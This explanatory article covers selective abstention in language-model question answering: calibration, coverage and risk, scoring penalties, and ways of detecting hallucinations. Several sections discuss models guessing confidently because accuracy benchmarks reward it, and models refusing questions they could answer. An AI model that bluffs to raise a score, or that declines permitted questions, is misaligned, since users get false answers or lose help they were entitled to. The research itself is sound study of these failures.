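# Selective abstention in language model question answering: telling supported facts, conclusions, hypotheses and unverifiable claims apart

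## What a model can do when it may not know

Selective abstention means that a question-answering system answers the questions it can probably get right and declines the rest. The idea is older than today's language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It matters more for them because they write fluently on almost any subject, and their false answers usually look as plausible as their true ones.

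*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" as an example of an ambiguous question. A model can answer plainly and say 2006. It can hedge, wording the answer so that it commits to less ("probably 2006"). It can give part of an answer, the year of the Daniel Craig film, and leave open the year of the older film with the same title. It can ask which film the user means. Or it can say that it doesn't know. A longer reply may mix supported facts, conclusions drawn from evidence, hypotheses and claims that nobody could check, so the system can also keep some of these and drop others.

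A system abstains when it declines to give a definite answer because it may be wrong or because the question has no settled answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), treats abstention as a spectrum, with replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." somewhere in the middle. Counting abstentions requires a cutoff, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) counts only replies that give no specific answer. By that rule, "probably 2006" is an answer, and it is wrong if the user meant the 1967 film.

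A system can fail by stating a confident falsehood, known as hallucination, or by refusing excessively, which means withholding an answer that it had right or could have supported. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and got three different titles, all wrong. It also got three wrong dates when it asked for his birthday. Declining to name the author of a novel called *Starlight Reverie* is correct, because Itai and colleagues took the title from a set of fictional ones. Declining to name the author of *Pride and Prejudice* is an excessive refusal, which is easy to overlook because it produces no false statement. A system can avoid hallucination by refusing every question, or avoid excessive refusal by answering every question, so a low rate of one failure means little without the rate of the other.

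### Where an answer comes from

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Training consists mostly of having the model predict the next token in huge amounts of text.

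OpenAI traces many hallucinations to pretraining. The training text doesn't label statements as true or false. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. If the date was rare or absent in the training text, the model can still produce one, such as "September 10", that fits the sentence as well as the true date would. It says "I don't know" only when training has made those words more likely than a date.

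A model can answer from memory, that is, from its parameters, or from documents that a search tool fetches or the user supplies, which it reads as part of its input before it writes. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested models both ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini declined far more often when answering from memory. It attempted 32% of the memory questions and got half of those right, whereas with a search tool it attempted 77% and got 87% of those right. These results don't isolate the effect of searching, because the two sets of questions were different and Cheng and colleagues had built the memory set from questions that five other models all missed. Models also differ greatly in how often they decline. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly 99% of the memory questions and was wrong on more than a fifth of them.

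A model may also have reason to abstain when it is given a document to answer from. The document may not contain the answer. Wen and colleagues include the question "Who moved to Hollywood in 2004?", paired with a passage about a move to Holyrood, in Edinburgh. Another of their examples asks how many stamps the USSR produced in 1938 and comes with an encyclopedia page that doesn't give the number. The passage may also contradict the model's memory. If the user has told the model to use only the supplied text, a statement from memory breaks that instruction even if it is true.

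### Coverage, risk and confidence

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formal definitions of coverage and selective risk. A system consists of a function *f*, which produces an answer to question *x*, and a function *g*, which decides whether to release it, with *g*(*x*) = 1 for answering and 0 for abstaining. Coverage is the probability that *g*(*x*) = 1, or the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the expected loss of *f*(*x*) given that *g*(*x*) = 1. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, selective risk is the share of released answers that are wrong. A system can usually lower this risk by being more selective, but doing so reduces its coverage.

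Accuracy over all questions does not show this trade-off. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its 2025 model gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Its accuracy was slightly higher, but its selective risk was 76% at 99% coverage. The newer model's selective risk was lower but still 54%, at 48% coverage.

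To decide which answers to release, a system needs a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares three ways to get one: reading off the probability the model assigns to its answer, asking the model to state a number, and sampling several answers to see how many agree. The score should depend on an answer's meaning, not its wording. For example, a model asked whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare may reply "Shylock" or "Shylock in Merchant of Venice". In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) want both replies to get similarly high confidence.

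Confidence can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the fraction of answers that are correct. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

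The table shows an invented case in which a model drafts answers to ten questions, six of them right and four wrong. Three methods each assign a confidence to every answer, and the system releases an answer if its confidence is at least 0.5.

| Question | Drafted answer | Graded confidence | Flat confidence | Inflated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
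| 3 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 6 | right | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 7 | right | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| **Coverage** | | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| **Selective risk** | | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **Calibration error** | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
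| **Discrimination (AUROC)** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With graded confidence, the system releases five answers, of which one, the answer to question 5, is a confident falsehood. Questions 6 and 7 are excessive refusals. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and the share correct, averaged over groups of answers with equal confidence and weighted by group size. It is zero here because four of the five answers at 0.80 are right, as are two of the five at 0.40. The AUROC is computed by pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the lower in 2. The other 10 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

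A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is also perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is tied in all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so no cut-off can separate out the errors. The system releases all ten answers, four of them wrong, if the cut-off is 0.60 or below, and none if it is higher. Grimbly makes the same point with a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer.

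Inflated confidence goes wrong the other way round. A user who sees 85% next to an answer would not guess that every answer with that number is false. But the ranking is perfect, and somebody who has tested the system can move the cut-off to 0.90 and get 60% coverage with no errors at all. As Lamb and colleagues stress, neither property implies the other. Calibration lets a reader take the number at face value, while discrimination is what makes selection possible. (Where the cut-off ought to lie is a further matter, which depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.)

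Bad calibration is also much easier to repair than bad ranking. A developer can collect test answers, fit a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, and use it to convert later confidence scores. For any model, a curve that always rises keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking. Grimbly tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. He measured the share of questions a model could answer, most confident first, while keeping its error rate no higher than its own error rate in English. The average was 7.6%. Recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, but in that test the share stayed at 7.5%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 51%. At that standard, the models would have had to withhold most of their correct answers, even after recalibration. These are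 fairly small models picking from fixed options, and the figures may not carry over to free-form answers from larger ones.

### Grounds for abstaining

Wen and colleagues sort the reasons to abstain under three headings: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values.

The query category covers questions that are defective or have no available answer, whichever model receives them. For example, "What causes the symptoms?" is incomplete, and no one could know the answer to "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" The *Casino Royale* question also belongs here, and it shows why confidence alone can't determine whether a model should answer. A model may be quite sure of 2006, and right about the film it has in mind, but still be answering a question the user didn't ask.

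The model's knowledge category covers questions that have an answer, but one this model is unlikely to produce. The survey's example is "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" He was a German film and theatre director, obscure enough that a model may have learned little about him. A larger model, or the same model with a search tool, might answer correctly.

The survey turns its headings into three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its drafted answer, and how well the question and answer accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1, and the designer chooses a rule for everything in between. Combining the scores into one would hide the reason for abstaining, which determines what the system should do next. It should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question and search for missing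 knowledge. Neither will help with a question about transport in 2050, so the best the system can do is explain why it can't know, or offer an answer labelled as a forecast. Wen and colleagues also argue that abstention should lead to more information rather than end the conversation.

Human values are grounds for abstaining when an answer might endanger someone or invade their privacy, or when a question treats the model as a person ("Can you promise to keep my secrets?"). Refusing because of harm differs from epistemic abstention, which depends on the query or the model's knowledge, though the replies can look alike. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of requests that show the difference. One of their templates asks how to find a person's phone number. The model should decline if the person is fictional,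 because there is nothing to find, and also if the person is real and the number is private, even if it has the number. Better evidence could turn an epistemic abstention into an answer, but it would not make it acceptable to share a private number.

Models separate the reasons for abstaining less clearly in their internal activity. Son and colleagues compared the activity of six models on requests they refused and on near-identical ones they answered. The shifts associated with refusing for lack of knowledge and for safety pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). Itai and colleagues found that shifting a small model's activity along the direction for one reason changed how often it abstained for the others. Training a model to be more careful about harm may therefore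 also make it abstain more on factual questions, and a test that counts all refusals together would not show which kind had changed.

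## When withholding an answer beats guessing

Where a system should set its cut-off for answering depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a drafted answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This beats the 0 points for abstaining only when *p* is greater than

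*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call *t* the correctness threshold in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If an error loses three times as many points as a right answer earns, *L* is 3 and *t* is 0.75. An answer that is 60% likely to be right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the system should withhold it even though it is more likely right than wrong. At 90%, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the system should answer.

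The rule needs accurate probabilities, as the ten drafted answers in the earlier table show. With *L* = 3, the system with graded confidence releases the five answers at 0.80, four of which are right, and scores 4 − 3 = 1. The system with inflated confidence releases all ten, because all of its probabilities are above 0.75, and scores 6 − 12 = −6. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, also points out that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

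The rule is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked it out for pattern recognition, where a machine sorts inputs into classes. The best such machine rejects an input whenever the probability of its most likely class is below a fixed threshold, and the penalties for errors and rejections determine that threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with this approach.

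### Why no single threshold suits every question

Probability theory doesn't determine how large *L* should be. In 1876 the mathematician W. K. Clifford told the Metaphysical Society that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence" (Oliveira, *Clifford, William Kingdon*). The philosopher William James replied in 1896 that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. Somebody who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth, so how much weight to give each aim depends on one's values. James thought Clifford was too afraid of being fooled.

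In the formula, Clifford would set *L* very high for every question, while James would let it vary. James advised waiting for the evidence when nothing forces a decision, as with most scientific questions, but a court has to decide on the best evidence it can get. Both men were writing about belief, not about what to tell other people, but a question-answering system faces the same trade-off, since it can avoid all hallucination by never answering.

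The harm an error does also depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people an elevator can carry. Even the same question can call for different thresholds for answering. The lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) give the example of a birthday, which hardly matters in casual conversation but matters a great deal in a hospital that uses it to check that a patient gets the right treatment.

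If abstaining loses *c* points instead of scoring 0, the threshold for answering falls to (*L* − *c*) / (1 + *L*). With *L* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the answer with a 60% chance of being right is now worth giving.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and three colleagues, two of them also at OpenAI, try to explain why models still guess after developers have trained them not to state falsehoods. They published the paper in *Nature* in April 2026, after a 2025 preprint.

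Kalai and colleagues' first premise, about scoring, is arithmetic and hard to dispute. Most tests report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. This means *L* = 0, so the threshold is also 0. Abstentions and wrong answers both earn nothing, so guessing can only raise the score. Even a random guess at a birthday is right one time in 365. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer, as long as the number of possible answers is finite.

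"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks (standard test sets) featured on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate replies to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but Google and OpenAI cite results from several of them when they release models.

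The second premise is that developers use these scores to choose models, and the data, architectures and algorithms that go into them. If they do, then of two models with the same knowledge, the one that guesses scores higher and is more likely to be chosen, so guessing persists. Kalai and colleagues have less evidence for this premise, because they show which scores companies publish but not how companies choose between candidate models. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary of the work that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

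The SimpleQA results quoted earlier for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini illustrate the incentive. Kalai and colleagues reran the test, referring to gpt-5-thinking-mini as GPT-5-mini. The last three rows of the table show their results under different penalties.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Points per 100 questions, *L* = 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
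| Points per 100 questions, *L* = 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Points per 100 questions, *L* = 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

The older model scores higher only when the penalty for an error is below about 8% of the credit for a right answer. Above that, GPT-5-mini scores higher. At *L* = 1, though, a model that never answered would score higher than both.

When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini, the newer model, got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's earlier, lower score therefore came from declining more questions, not from having less knowledge. The extra answers it gave when told to guess, on about 62% of all questions, raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of these extra answers was right, so withholding them had been sensible unless the penalty for a wrong answer was very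 low. The comparison also counts somewhat against the second premise, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test.

Published criticism mostly concerns causation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, missing knowledge and a reward for answering anyway, but don't separate them by experiment. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats the effect of rewards as a hypothesis with some support from theory and training studies. It calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random and measure hallucination, useful coverage and unnecessary abstention on the same questions.

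Benchmarks may not be the main source of the pressure either, because developers also train models on human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. New scoring rules on leaderboards would not change that preference. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) supports the selection premise with an economic model in which a system without grounds for an answer invents one to get an evaluator to select it. That shows how selection could produce hallucination, but it isn't evidence of how companies choose their models.

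*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account altogether. It argues that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must always produce some continuation, so it can only guess. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and instructions can change how often a model produces it. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions under the ordinary prompt and to 1.5% when told to guess.

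### Where the guesses come from

Kalai and colleagues also have a theorem about why base models, which have had pretraining but no further training, produce falsehoods.

The theorem relates writing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

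error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right date. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model assigns to statements above the cut-off with their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, since a model with a gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. A base model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate some that are false.

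A second theorem puts a number on this for arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer, picked at random and unrelated to any other. The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

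where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% or more wrong. The corrections matter for small datasets. With a billion examples they take about one percentage point off the floor, but with a million they lower it to under 8%.

In the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the errors come from facts the model has never seen, not from forgetting facts it saw only once. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how common unseen facts are, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a sample appeared only once, about a fifth of further draws should be new. Training provides no information about the answers to these new questions, so no method can do better than chance on them.

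The supplement also describes a calibrated model that comes close to this floor. It memorizes every fact in its training data and spreads its guesses evenly over the possible answers to other questions. It outputs "I don't know" only as often as that response follows the question in the training distribution, whether or not it has the answer. Adding abstentions to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem.

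These results assume training data without errors, a single way to state each fact, and questions from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contain mistakes or facts have several wordings. They report that a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration. But singletons don't explain every hallucination, since models also invent references to publications, which usually get many mentions. Kalai and colleagues think this may be because neural networks store such information poorly.

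The theorems don't show that hallucination is inevitable in the chatbots people use. The lower bound is weak if *δ* is large, and further training can make it large. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and its *δ* is close to 1. In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI describes a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. The preprint also reprints charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model on rewards for its outputs. Experiments are needed to find out how many of the original errors remain after such training, because these theorems don't answer that question.

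### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics," which include the scoring rule in the question. For example, if abstaining earns 75% credit, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A penalty of 3 for errors gives the same threshold. (The preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2.) Some school exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also used penalties for errors and told students about them.

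In February 2026 they tried this on four models with the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if it judges the two consistent, and otherwise abstains. Each table cell shows the average score without this check and then with it.

| Model | *L* = 0, not stated | *L* = 1, not stated | *L* = 0, stated | *L* = 1, stated |
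|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, the check helps every model. However, the gains at *L* = 0 come from a different procedure, because the instructions there told the models never to abstain, so they picked the better of their two answers instead.

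The check also helps at *L* = 1 when the model isn't told about the penalty, so penalizing errors is enough to make this method worthwhile. Stating the penalty has a separate benefit because the models can adjust to it. Without the check, stating it in the question raises GPT-5's score at *L* = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, each scored below zero without the check, so it would have done better by declining every question.

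### When nobody states a threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold, so ordinary questions are closer to real use than questions with open rubrics. A model that does well with a stated penalty may still misjudge the stakes when a user asks about a medicine without stating one. Tests could score each question by the harm an error would do, but they note that this harm is difficult to assess. A developer can also put a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, but this helps only if the model follows it.

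Other experiments cast doubt on whether models adjust to a stated penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.09 to 0.99. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found leading models "effectively penalty-blind". The *Nature* experiment found a stronger response, perhaps because it used different models and simpler factual questions.

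A model can abstain more often without following the threshold it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. Larger models may do better.

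A developer can instead apply the rule outside the model, with a program that blocks any answer whose stated confidence is below *t*. Wang and colleagues calculated how this would have changed scores on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. It would have raised the scores of all ten models they list, including GPT-5-mini's from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten would still have scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, because they were too confident in wrong answers. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91%, with a calibration error of 0.84.

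## How well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

A confidence threshold for answering works only if right answers usually get higher confidence than wrong ones. A system can take its confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from the model's own estimate that the answer is correct, from how much the answer changes when the system repeats the question, or from activity inside the network. Each signal misses some errors, and errors that the model repeats every time are the hardest to detect.

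### Scoring a single answer

The signal that takes the least extra computation is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, which it computes anyway. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with length. An answer of four tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.66, and an answer of eight such tokens has a probability of 0.43. Systems usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives both answers the same score.

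Wording is still a problem, because a model may put most of its probability on one answer but split it among several phrasings, such as the two Shylock replies. Including formatting in the average can also make token probability less useful. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fill in a fixed template. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over the answer field, but 0.64 when averaged over the whole output.

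A method called P(True) shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible next tokens:

P(True) = *p*("True") / (*p*("True") + *p*("False")).

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports that, for Qwen3-14B, this score has an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. The model evaluates its answer with the same parameters that produced it, so a mistake repeated often in the training text can make both the wrong answer and the token "True" likely.

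A system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works even when the developer hides the token probabilities. Results vary widely. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, stated confidence performed close to chance, and the model used only 8 different values across 10,705 answers, which limits the choice of cut-off. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) reported AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 on TriviaQA in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. These are much stronger models, which may explain the difference, but the figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively, on 99 questions.

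Meyer and colleagues also checked every apparent error by hand. This raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%, mostly because the automatic grading had rejected right answers. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but he won eight. When a grader marks a confident right answer wrong, the model appears overconfident, so grading errors may partly explain some poor results in the literature.

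The number also depends on how and when the system asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request but kept the answers fixed, the number crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that asking after the model has answered generally works better than asking before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79, though the gains for factual recall were modest. Confidence expressed in words seems to be weaker still. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that token probability and the variation in meaning across samples both ranked answers better than verbal confidence did on every dataset, averaged over five models.

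### Asking the question again

If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently the next time. A system can therefore ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. Simple matching treats differently worded answers as disagreement, though. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

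semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of group *i*. The main version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses each group's share of the samples.

Suppose a system asks a language model ten times what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and each reply is worded differently.

| Meaning of the answer | Samples | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
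|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (right) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D (wrong) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR (wrong) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | 10 | 1.0 | **0.90** |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. A method that compared wordings would also give 2.30 here, even though six of the answers agree in meaning. Entropy also depends on how the other four answers are distributed, which simple agreement ignores. The most common answer has 60% support whether those four fall into two groups or all differ, but the entropy rises to 1.23 if they all differ.

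Grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Errors that a model makes consistently are a more serious problem. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. A common misconception isn't arbitrary in this way. If faulty training text has led a model to put 95% of its probability on a false answer, ten samples will all give that answer about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the entropy estimated from those samples will then be zero. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the model's own distribution, which favours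 the wrong answer.

When Meyer and colleagues asked each question three more times, all three new answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. One of the repeated errors was about the historical origin of the ambulance.

### Reading the network's activity

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch's probe takes the last layer's 2,304 numbers at the end of the answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. It had an AUROC of 0.88.

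Unlike agreement, a probe doesn't need the answer to vary, so it can learn to spot repeated errors if its training examples include them. But what it learns may not carry over to other questions. A similar probe in Farquhar and colleagues' study did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset. In Alves and Vermeersch's study, about 98% of the answers were to questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Their probe's AUROC was only 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70) on the 164 answers from TruthfulQA, where the model answers from memory and the wrong options are common misconceptions. So this probe did little to catch the errors that agreement misses.

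| Signal | Farquhar and colleagues | Alves and Vermeersch | Meyer and colleagues (DeepSeek, Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.69 | 0.80 | – |
| Model's verdict on its answer | 0.70 | – | 0.92, 0.96 |
| Stated confidence | – | near 0.5 | 0.96, 0.94 |
| Agreement across samples | – | – | 0.77, 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | – | – |
| Probe | 0.69 | 0.88 | – |

The AUROCs in the table are comparable only within a column, because the models and questions differ between columns. Farquhar and colleagues averaged over six open models from 2023 and five datasets, and their token-probability score is an entropy over wordings. Meyer and colleagues asked for the verdict as a number instead of reading token probabilities. Even so, the table gives little reason to expect one signal to be best everywhere.

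A signal may also get a high AUROC only because it recognises hard questions. Alves and Vermeersch trained classifiers on the text of the passage, question and answer, without access to the model, and they reached 0.80, as good as token probability. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. Such a score can help a system decide which questions to answer, but it can't help it pick the right answer from several drafts.

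### Familiar names and invented answers

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a network, offers some evidence on why a model declines one question and invents an answer to another. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's activity down into "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Some features responded to films, athletes and other entities the model could recall facts about, while others responded to unfamiliar ones. Changing the strength of these features changed whether the chat model declined to answer.

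Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude declines to answer by default. A longer account in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it had no definitive record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered basketball. The researchers could also induce a hallucination by switching on the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, which led the model to name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

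The same mechanism can produce a wrong answer without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. His name had partly activated the known-entity features, which held back the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't reliably name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined without intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

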